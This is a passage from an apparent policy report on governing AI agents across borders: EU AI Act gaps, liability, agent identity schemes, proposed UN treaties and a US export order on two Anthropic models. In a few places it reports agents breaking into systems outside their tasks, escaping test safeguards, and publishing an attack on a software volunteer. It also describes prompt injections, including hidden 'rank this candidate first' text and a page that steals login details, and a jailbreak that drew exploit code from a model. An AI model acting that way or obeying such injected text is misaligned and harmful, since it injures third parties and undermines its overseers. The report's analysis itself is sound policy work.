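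Enforcement first fails at the requirement to appoint a representative in the EU. As the Act is worded, a provider based abroad must appoint one before it makes a high-risk system available on the EU market. A company covered only because its system's output is used in the EU never makes the system available there, so it would not have to appoint a representative, and the authorities would have nobody in Europe to contact.

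The AI Act's rules on tools also fail when an agent chooses its own tools. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company whose tools the system uses, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. Only free and open-source tools are exempt. The July amendments made a missing agreement punishable by a fine. But an agent working on a hiring decision in France can choose a Singaporean service in seconds, which leaves no time for an agreement, and the company running the service will not know that it took part in the decision.

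An unvetted tool can create legal problems even before 2027. If the service also inferred applicants' emotions from their faces, the ranking could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission's guidelines extend to recruitment. The contractor would face the greatest legal risk because it was using the system, even though it never chose the service.

For now, the applicants' best protection is EU data protection law. It requires a legal safeguard when personal data leaves the EU, often a contract with the recipient. Nobody had a contract with the service in Singapore. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. The ranked list could meet that test, and the French authorities have jurisdiction over the employer.

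### Whether rules for products suit agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate legal category, and that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards a finding of systemic risk. There is a good case for the Commission's reading. The Act defines an AI system as one with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. A special law on agents would have to define "agent", a word that people use inconsistently, and companies could design their products to fall outside the definition.

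Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports a warning from Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system might miss agents' autonomous actions. This concern looks weak, because the definition lists decisions among its examples of outputs, and the list is not exhaustive. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice.

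Gardhouse and colleagues mainly object that the Act treats AI as a finished product whose risks a provider can assess before sale. They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation. Models have become far more capable since then, so the losses mean little today. The difference in performance between the two offices is better evidence for the objection, because testing the agent in one setting had not predicted how it would behave in another.

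The complaint is only partly right, because providers of high-risk systems will also have to manage risks throughout a system's life, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. Deciding what to measure is harder. The Act requires providers to declare how accurate a system is, but there is no single correct ranking of 400 applicants. A provider could measure agreement with human recruiters, but that would count the recruiters' prejudices as accuracy along with their judgment. Human oversight is also limited. The Act requires a way to stop the system, which helps while the list is a draft but not after the agent has sent 390 rejections.

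Gardhouse and colleagues also object that too many companies share responsibility, and that a model's developer cannot foresee every tool an agent will use or every setting it will run in. The July amendments partly address this by requiring a company that hands over the role of provider to give the new provider documentation, details of known failures and access for testing. But the company owes none of this if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which is when the new provider is most likely to lack support.

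On misuse, Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the attacks listed in the Act don't match those on agents. They cite a web page with hidden instructions that led an agent to steal its user's login details. A job applicant could try the same trick by writing "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page. This criticism seems overstated, because the Act's list includes inputs designed to make a model err, such as the white text. But providers lack a standard for how much protection is enough.

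The shortage of supervisors is harder to dismiss. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit just before its new powers began. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face days earlier. The amended Act promises the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The office can appoint outside experts, ask national authorities to inspect on its behalf and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. The Commission has also invited bids for help evaluating agents.

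Thirty-six people may be enough to examine the few most advanced models, but not every agent used to screen job applications. No one else will necessarily examine those agents, because providers of hiring systems may certify their own compliance. For systems that do need outside certification, the July amendments list the technologies that certifiers can be approved to assess, including "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies".

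Warthon adds that when agents call tools at run time, the chain of actions becomes harder to see and easier to attack. Much of this depends on how the provider designs the agent. A provider could limit the agent to approved tools, require it to ask before using others, and log the operator and country behind every call. The Act also lets a provider assess planned changes in advance, so the original assessment could cover a whole class of tools. The customer would lose some of the flexibility that makes an agent useful, and an approved tool may still pass the data to an unapproved service. But a provider that faces fines from December 2027 for missing agreements has a strong reason to accept a closed list of tools.

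### Who pays, in which court and under which law

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets. A person harmed by an AI system can complain to an authority, but the Act gives no right to damages. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so victims must rely on general rules.

If the agent ranked an applicant in Lyon last because the language service misunderstood her accent, the EU's Brussels I Regulation would decide which court could hear her claim. She could sue the employer in France because it is based there. For defendants outside the EU, the regulation mostly leaves the question to national law. The French Civil Code lets French citizens sue foreigners in French courts, and Brussels I extends that right to anyone who lives in France, so she could also sue the American company and the Indian contractor there. If the American company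 had operated through an Irish subsidiary, she could sue the subsidiary in Ireland, or in France as the place where the damage occurred. She could not use the rule that lets consumers sue at home any trader that directs its business to their country, because a job applicant is not a consumer.

The Rome II Regulation then determines which country's law governs most claims outside contract. The general rule is the law of the country where the direct damage occurs, wherever the cause lay. The applicant lost a chance of a job in Lyon, so French law would probably apply despite the American servers, Indian contractor and Singaporean tool. A court can depart from the rule if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

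Rome II does not cover defamation or invasions of privacy, a gap that matters when agents write and publish. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an agent that published an attack on a software volunteer who had rejected its contribution. A European victim of such an attack would have to rely on national rules to determine which country's law applies.

Under a separate rule for defective products, the law of the victim's home country applies if the product was marketed there, with other countries' laws as fallbacks. A manufacturer that could not reasonably have foreseen sales in those countries can insist on its own country's law. An American company that sold its agent only in India might use that argument.

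The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after sale from updates or learning under its control.

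When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Depending on its mandate, a representative appointed under the AI Act could therefore have to pay for an agent's mistakes, and it will presumably charge for that risk.

The directive would not help the applicant in Lyon. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data, but not a lost job or discrimination as such. It also applies only to products on the EU market. A French customer whose agent deleted family photographs would have a much stronger claim.

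The claimant may win in France and still be unable to enforce the judgment abroad. An American court would usually refuse to enforce it if the French court lacked an adequate link to the defendant, and the claimant's home address alone would probably not be enough. India does not enforce French judgments directly, so she would have to bring a new case there. Her lawyer would most likely advise her to sue the employer and let it recover the money from the contractor.

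### The American approach

No US federal statute specifically addresses AI agents. The Straits Times' *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* describes a patchwork of state laws and existing federal agencies, and says the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" to override the states. Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions. If the same agent ranked applicants for an employer in Ohio, no federal rule would require its builder to classify it, document it or appoint a representative.

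General law still applies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company whose software had screened his applications. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that the company was liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The court order that kept Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon's systems was also based on older law. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

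American law offers people abroad less protection. Courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provided otherwise, so the applicant in Lyon could not expect to use American employment law against the agent's builder. She could, however, ask an American judge for evidence under a federal statute that lets judges order people and companies in the United States to produce it for foreign court cases. The judge may refuse, but the request could help her because the builder holds the instructions and logs she needs, and the AI Act gives access to such records mainly to authorities.

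Warthon concludes that EU and US law are both incomplete, and looks to technical standards and to models trained to follow the law and written principles. Both approaches depend on developers choosing to adopt them. The EU's transparency duty covers an agent's dealings with people but not with websites or tools, and no US federal statute requires an agent to tell a website or tool who operates it.

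## Identity standards for agents and a proposed UN convention

Even if a law required agents to name their operators, websites would still need a way to check that the names were correct. China has begun issuing identity codes for agents, and a United Nations agency is doing preparatory work for international standards. Other governments want common rules for the models that agents run on, with tests, incident reports and perhaps an inspectorate. None of these projects gives one state power over a company in another, but some would make it easier to find out which company to pursue.

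### What an agent's identity has to link

An agent's identity has to connect the software that acted, the person or company answerable for it, the permissions they gave it, and a record of what it did. With a working identity system, the Japanese firm in the Osaka booking would receive the order along with a credential, which is a digitally signed statement that the firm's computers could check. The credential might show that a verified customer stood behind the agent and had let it spend up to a certain sum. If the agent then reserved ten rooms, the firm would have a signed record of who had authorised what.

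Users cannot give an agent every permission it needs. A Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq describes a recent case in the Guangzhou Internet Court about agent software that could read and operate other companies' apps. The court issued an interim order to stop the software's distribution, reasoning that such an agent needs permission from the app as well as from the user. The commentary compares this to Amazon's case against Perplexity. In both China and the United States, then, a credential that proved only the user's consent would not settle whether an agent may access a service.

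*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways to issue an identity to an agent, which differ in who can see the owner's name. Companies that sell access-control software already register their customers' agents and tie each one to a named sponsor, so the business running the system knows the name. The EU's digital identity wallet lets users choose what to reveal, if anything. A state can keep the name and release it only to investigators. Alternatively, several bodies can each hold part of a cryptographic key, so that nobody can read the name until enough of them cooperate.

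### China's policy and the split-knowledge scheme

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government agencies issued the country's first policy on AI agents. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the agencies commit only to "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities, help agents find one another, and hold information about their developers, interfaces and certificates. The agencies also plan to distinguish between decisions only the user may take, decisions the user can authorise the agent to take, and decisions the agent may take alone, and to look at ways to trace agents' actions. Agents in sensitive sectors could face filing requirements, tests and recalls, while office and entertainment agents would mostly be subject to self-assessment and industry rules. The Mondaq commentary classes the text as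 a policy document, so the policy does not by itself require anyone to register an agent.

Within weeks, on 26 June, China's market regulator announced seven national technical standards for connecting agents, two of which cover identity codes and identity management, as UDN's *大陸發布首套智能體互聯國家標準 擬建立Agent「數位身分證」* (2026) reported. These standards are also guidance, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). At a meeting in Beijing in July, the organisers issued the first codes, about 2,000 of them, to agents in key industries. They have published an English translation, plan Russian and Arabic ones, and want to promote the standards in Southeast Asia and beyond.

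The May policy does not specify who could find out an agent's owner. A paper by He and colleagues gives a detailed answer, but it is separate from the policy and has no legal force. They work for a Hong Kong technology company and three Chinese state bodies, and they describe a system that their own institutions built. They planned to launch it publicly in the third quarter of 2026 and report no data on its use. Yicai does not connect the 2,000 codes with this system.

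The authors call their design split-knowledge binding, because two government agencies each hold half of the link between an agent and its owner. It works in four steps:

1. The owner proves their identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a facial check. The ministry keeps the name and sends a reference number to the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency. Any other service would get a different number for the same person.
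2. The owner links each agent to that number. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the center registers the public one and issues a credential stating that a verified person stands behind the agent.
3. When the agent calls a service that wants accountability, it generates a fresh proof from the credential. The service checks the proof and stores it without learning the owner's name.
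4. To trace a harmful act, a legal authority orders the center to give up the reference number for that agent, then orders the ministry to match the number to a name.

For an agent that belongs to a company, the national register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

This improves on a single database. The ministry would hold the names and the center would hold the agent records, so a hacker or corrupt official at either one would not see who is behind an agent. Shops and platforms would hold no names to leak or sell. The center can also cancel a credential, and any service that checks credentials will then refuse the agent's next call.

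The scheme is weaker at finding the person who is to blame. Someone can pay a stranger to pass the facial check once and then link any number of agents to the stranger's name. An agent that starts helper agents may share its keys with them, so a trace leads to the whole group and not to the one that acted. A victim cannot look up the owner and has to persuade the authorities to start a trace.

It also works only when an agent presents its credential. An agent that gets into a website through a security hole, as OpenAI's did at the Medicare portal, will not present one. He and his colleagues accept that such harms would have to be traced with ordinary evidence. Their system therefore suits disputes over purchases and contracts much better than break-ins.

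### Why the credential stops at the border

Suppose an agent registered in Shanghai had made the Osaka booking. The Japanese firm could check the signature on the credential, but a valid signature would prove only that a Chinese agency issued the credential, which has no legal effect in Japan. If the agent cheated the firm, a Japanese court could not order the center or the ministry to open its records and would have to ask China for help.

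Mutual recognition, an arrangement by which one country accepts another's registration or certificate as valid, would fill part of this gap. He and colleagues know of no such agreement for agent identities, and compare a Chinese agent credential in Europe to a Chinese identity card at a foreign border. For people, an EU regulation requires member states to accept each other's approved electronic identities for online public services and sets common levels of assurance. No comparable authority exists between China and Japan.

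He and his colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the market for agents will split along that line. They present this as testable, but it depends on who decides which courts are strong. It seems at least as likely that states will accept each other's credentials for ordinary trade but refuse to identify anyone in political cases, which is roughly how extradition already works.

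### What the ITU can standardise

On 9 July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The group plans to produce common definitions, designs for identity systems, criteria for assessing agents' security, and a plan for later standards (ITU, 2026). Its first two meetings are scheduled for Paris in November and Geneva in January 2027.

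The focus group does only preparatory work and reports to Study Group 17, the ITU security experts who write the standards. Study Group 17 had already opened a work item on agent security in April (letter from ITU-T SG17, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, 54 governments backed the focus group, and developing countries sent most of the delegations to Study Group 17's June meeting.

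The ITU's terms of reference exclude AI governance, the protocols that agents use, and national digital identity, which the ITU treats as a matter for each country. The group can still study the format of a "delegation artefact", a digital record of what a user has allowed an agent to do. It can also examine how one country's systems might read another's credentials, using travel documents as one model.

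Passports show the limits of a technical standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization, another UN agency, standardises the machine-readable page and the chip, so an officer at Osaka airport can read a Brazilian passport, but Japan still decides whether to admit the traveller. A standard for agents could similarly specify how an agent proves its identity, how systems enforce its permissions and what evidence it must leave. Governments would still have to decide who must use the standard, who inspects, what the penalties are and which countries' courts may ask who is behind an agent.

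Speed is another problem. The Next Web (2026) expects companies to settle on their own methods before the ITU finishes. That could still produce a common technical language, but the companies with the most customers would choose it, and most governments would have no part in writing it.

### Registering agents like companies

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that a credential solves only half of the problem. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an act to a human, from "thick" identity, which tells one agent from another. It argues that thick identity matters because owners will increasingly not know what their agents are doing, so penalising the owner will do little to change the agent's behaviour. Penalising an agent first requires a legal definition of where that agent begins and ends. This is difficult when software can copy itself, as in the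 paper's opening example, where an agent does so seventeen times to fix a home internet connection.

One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like a company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each official act would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, so every contract would be traceable to a registered entity and its identifiable owners. Those owners could be liable for a harm if they could reasonably have prevented it.

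The argument for thick identity is more speculative. An A-corp would own the money and compute that its agents need. The agents controlling it would therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste its assets or break the law at its expense. Badly run A-corps would go broke. The authors expect that, over time, the survivors would behave like single actors with stable goals, and a court could deter them by taking their assets. This assumes that agents plan far enough ahead for a fine to deter them, and nobody has tested it at scale.

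Courts in most countries already recognise companies formed abroad, so a Japanese firm could sue a Delaware A-corp without a new treaty on agent identity. Arbel and colleagues do not stress this advantage of their proposal. But an owner could exploit well-known weaknesses in company law by registering in a lenient country, hiding behind a nominee and leaving the A-corp too little money to pay damages. The certificate has the same gap as the Chinese credential, because an agent can break into a server without using either. Arbel and colleagues conclude that voluntary registration would not be enough and that the law would have to make it compulsory.

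### Checks on people who rent computers

The cloud is an obvious place to enforce such a requirement, because most agents run on rented machines. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to the "know your customer" rules under which banks verify who opens an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for the cloud. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreigners who used their machines to train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

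The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had issued no final rule when President Joe Biden left office in January 2025. The proposed customer checks came from a presidential order that Donald Trump signed at the end of his first term, and the reporting duty came from Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which removed the instruction behind the reporting duty. He left his own order in place, so the department could have finished the customer checks, but the proposal appears to have stalled. American cloud companies still screen customers against sanctions lists, which is a narrower task.

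The rule would have helped less with agents than the comparison with banks suggests. In the Osaka booking, the hyperscaler's customer is the US agent company, which is easy to identify, and the hyperscaler never deals with the user in São Paulo. A customer check would be more useful against someone who downloads a free model and rents American machines to run it as an agent, but that person could switch to a provider in another country or use a computer at home. So the checks would work best if the main cloud countries adopted them together, and those countries would then need to trust each other's checks.

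### The Call for Control and Singapore's convention

Several governments have taken up the more basic question of whether the models inside agents are safe to release. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at the UN in New York. Its text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), carries the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

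Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list of signatories. India, Japan and Brazil were also missing. Of the four countries involved in the Osaka booking, only Ireland signed. The appeal remains open to others, but it lacks the support of the United States and China, the two governments with the most direct power over leading developers.

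Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most detailed duties to later agreements. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* gives the UN climate convention as the model. Singapore's prime minister had signed the Call, and the two initiatives overlap heavily.

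| | Call for Control | Singapore's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access | Rigorous tests before deployment, using methods that countries can compare |
| Incident reports | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Countries report serious incidents quickly across borders |
| Verification | UN members explore an institution that could "enable verification" | An international institution might take on some of the work of the nuclear inspectorate |
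| Legal form | Political statement | Possible treaty, with no published draft |

The request for testing fits poorly with the events that prompted it. The signatories cite AI systems that got around test safeguards and entered real systems, but Biometric Update notes that the recent cases happened during testing, before any release. A duty to test before deployment would not have prevented them and might have led to more. Rules on how to run the tests would be more relevant. The Call's "transparent safety protocols" could include such rules, though the Call does not say so.

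Incident reporting is the most practical of the three requests. A shared format and a single contact point would spare developers duplicate reports and might have kept OpenAI's notice out of a public mailbox. States could set this up without a treaty or a new institution.

Verification is the most ambitious. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and can enter nuclear sites because states signed agreements that let them in. The Call's signatories have not said what an AI inspector would examine, or at which capability thresholds the institution would convene states. Proposals to inspect computing capacity are more specific, and depend on cooperation from the countries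 that host the largest data centres.

According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, Balakrishnan identified the main obstacle as insufficient trust between states, now that advanced technology has become part of their rivalry. He thought it was too late to call for a halt and suggested starting with scientific cooperation, which countries can pursue even when they disagree about rules.

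Formal negotiations have not begun. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call. The General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, and the next large meeting is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, wants the Assembly to pass a resolution opening talks on Singapore's convention. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration.

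### What international law already requires of states

A convention would add to duties that states already have. The first is to respect other states' sovereignty, the principle that also keeps police from acting abroad without consent. Governments disagree about how it applies to computers. France holds that a cyberattack on French systems can breach its sovereignty, while Britain has argued since 2018 that there is no separate rule against breaching sovereignty in this way. The duty falls on states, and a break-in by a private company's agent counts as an act of the company's home state only if that state instructed, directed or controlled it. Nothing suggests that the US government had any part in OpenAI's research on Australian health statistics.

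States must also take care that people do not use their territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. Albania was liable because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The rule is hard to apply to agents because it depends on what the government knew, and a government usually learns of an incident after the company does.

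Environmental law is stricter and requires states to regulate dangerous activities in advance. In a 2025 opinion on climate change, the same court said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. It is disputed whether this reasoning extends to AI, but if it does, the United States might have to supervise how its developers test agents. In 2015, a UN expert group listed the duty not to knowingly allow harmful computer operations only as a voluntary norm.

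Human rights treaties require states to protect people against abuses by companies as well as by officials. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers people within a state's territory and jurisdiction, and the United States has long denied that it owes duties under the treaty to people abroad. An Australian patient whose records were read by an American AI agent would therefore have a better claim to protection from Australia than from the United States. The covenant also forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, which could limit how governments trace agents' owners. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

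All these rules reach companies indirectly because states make international law for one another. A company becomes subject to a treaty duty when a government puts the duty into domestic law. The UN's principles on business and human rights apply to companies directly, but they are not binding. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also reaches companies through governments, each of which can choose to apply the convention's rules to private companies or to deal with the risks they pose in some other way.

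A state that wanted to rely on international law after an incident would therefore have to sue another state. Australia would need to prove that the United States had been careless, which is a different matter from proving that OpenAI had. Australia would also need a court that could hear the case. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the court could probably hear the case only if the United States agreed.

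### Surveillance, enforcement and small developers

Identity schemes raise fears of surveillance, which He and colleagues openly acknowledge about their own system. China's two agencies belong to one state, which can order both to cooperate. The law limits tracing, but no technical control would block an improper request. The system does not notify owners of a trace, and no single body can combine the two agencies' logs to look for abuse. Because the center uses one number per owner, it can also see everything registered to that person, and cancelling the person's credentials could shut down all of their agents at once.

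The authors reply that registration is voluntary and that the design keeps names away from companies, which many owners may have more reason to fear. The first reply is weaker because, as the authors partly concede, owners will have little choice if enough banks, shops and public offices demand the credential. They suggest outside oversight, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics. They also admit that splitting a cryptographic key among several bodies would protect better against abuse, but say it would mean rebuilding the national identity service, an objection that doesn't apply to a country starting from nothing.

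Critics of the UN route doubt it will produce anything enforceable in time. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, told reporters that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison terms or fines in the billions. The history of climate treaties supports his point about timing. States adopted the climate convention in 1992, agreed binding emission targets for rich countries in 1997, and brought the targets into force only in 2005.

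His alternative also has problems. Australian prosecutors, for example, would have had to prove that OpenAI acted with intent. Existing law also leaves countries that have no leading developers dependent on Brussels and Washington. Governments can enforce existing law now while negotiating a convention for later, and a government that prosecuted a developer would bring to the negotiations facts that companies now disclose only when it suits them.

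The burden on small developers depends on which models and agents the rules cover. Biometric Update warns that broad pre-release requirements could burden small firms and delay legitimate security research. It cites a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University to add duties only where a model has serious hacking ability and its release would foreseeably expose others to harm. The Call is limited to "frontier" models, which few small firms build, but it does not define the term. Identity rules would affect many more small firms, because even a two-person company can sell an agent built on someone else's model. China's plan to rely on self-assessment for low-risk uses would spare many such firms in China.

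Abroad, the same firm could face a separate registration and test in every market. Large developers can pay for this, but the expense may keep small ones out. Mutual recognition would help small firms most, yet Singapore and the Call's signatories have so far asked only for comparable tests and common standards, which would still let each country require its own registration and test.

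## The American order against foreign use of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, three months before the Call for Control, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, by letter that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so on the evening of 12 June it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

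### The bypass, the letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused many requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

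Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a "jailbreak", or a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, officials checked the findings with the National Security Agency and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it.

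The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

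News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the key passage, which required a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The first half seems to cover everyone outside the United States, including an American on a trip to Osaka. The second half also applies inside the country, to people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. A transfer to a Brazilian student in Boston would therefore have required a licence if the student was on a visa, but not if they had a green card. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

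To cut off only those people, Anthropic would have had to check each user's citizenship or residence status as well as their location. A payment card or network address may suggest where someone is, but it doesn't show their citizenship. Checking is harder still for business customers, because their software sends requests to the model automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies, warns that the restriction could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that pass on foreign employees' requests. A model developer usually sees only the customer's account, so each customer would have to check its own staff and contractors.

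A digital identity that proved nationality without revealing a name could solve part of this problem. It would have spared American users in June, but it would also make such orders easier to issue, because the government could cut off foreigners without upsetting American customers.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later he lifted the requirement for both models, but not all former Mythos users regained access at once. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted in July that only approved American institutions could use Mythos and that Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

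In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and compute for official testing.

### What a letter to one company can do

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the regulations, under which a company can export something without sending it abroad. If an American laboratory shows a controlled chip design to a Brazilian engineer in Boston, this "release" is treated as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce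 Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that, if using a model counts as a release, an export can occur even when the model and the user are both in the United States.

The bureau normally publishes its controls, but it can also require a single company to get a licence for certain transactions by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. They usually concern particular buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The letter bound only Anthropic, which had strong reasons to obey quickly because wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison.

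Few people outside the department had a chance to review the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a congressional committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but an appeal against a refusal would normally have gone to Kessler himself.

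Challenging the order in court was a slower option. Congress exempted decisions under the export control act from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies, so a plaintiff has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion, an American legal-technology company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the statute. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, while the case was still pending.

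### Whether using a model online is an export

The legal dispute depends on what the order controlled. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and someone who has them can run a copy. Weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable. A control on weights would therefore affect some foreign employees but no ordinary users. It could also exclude researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

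The government has a better case for controlling Fable's outputs. If Fable wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the instructions might count as "technology", and the user would clearly have received them. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the models but no forbidden output. Most of what Fable produces, such as a translated email, has nothing to do with weapons or any other controlled item.

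The remaining basis for the order is access, but the department's own past opinions count against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as a service, not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use of controlled items. The House passed the bill in January, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power.

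Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities without seeing its weights, by sending it enough questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, which is also possible but laborious. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the running version as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the regulations but less persuasive about the risk, because distillation can be automated.

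Anthropic had a possible defence, since the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. But this defence would be awkward to combine with the argument that using Fable online does not release it because users never receive the model. On that reasoning, offering Fable online does not obviously disseminate it either.

Legal analysts also disagree about whether Commerce already had a published rule it could have used. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI exports created a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both describe the rule as rescinded. National Law Review shows that Commerce only announced that it would not enforce the rule, and that the text remains in the federal regulations. Commerce could probably revive the rule without new rule-making, but the rule covers weights, so it would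 not settle whether a prompt and a reply amount to an export.

The order's critics have the better argument about access under the law as it stood in June. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too doubted that remote use was an export. No court had tested the theory that it was by the time Commerce withdrew the order, so the department remains free to try it again.

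### The security case and the objections

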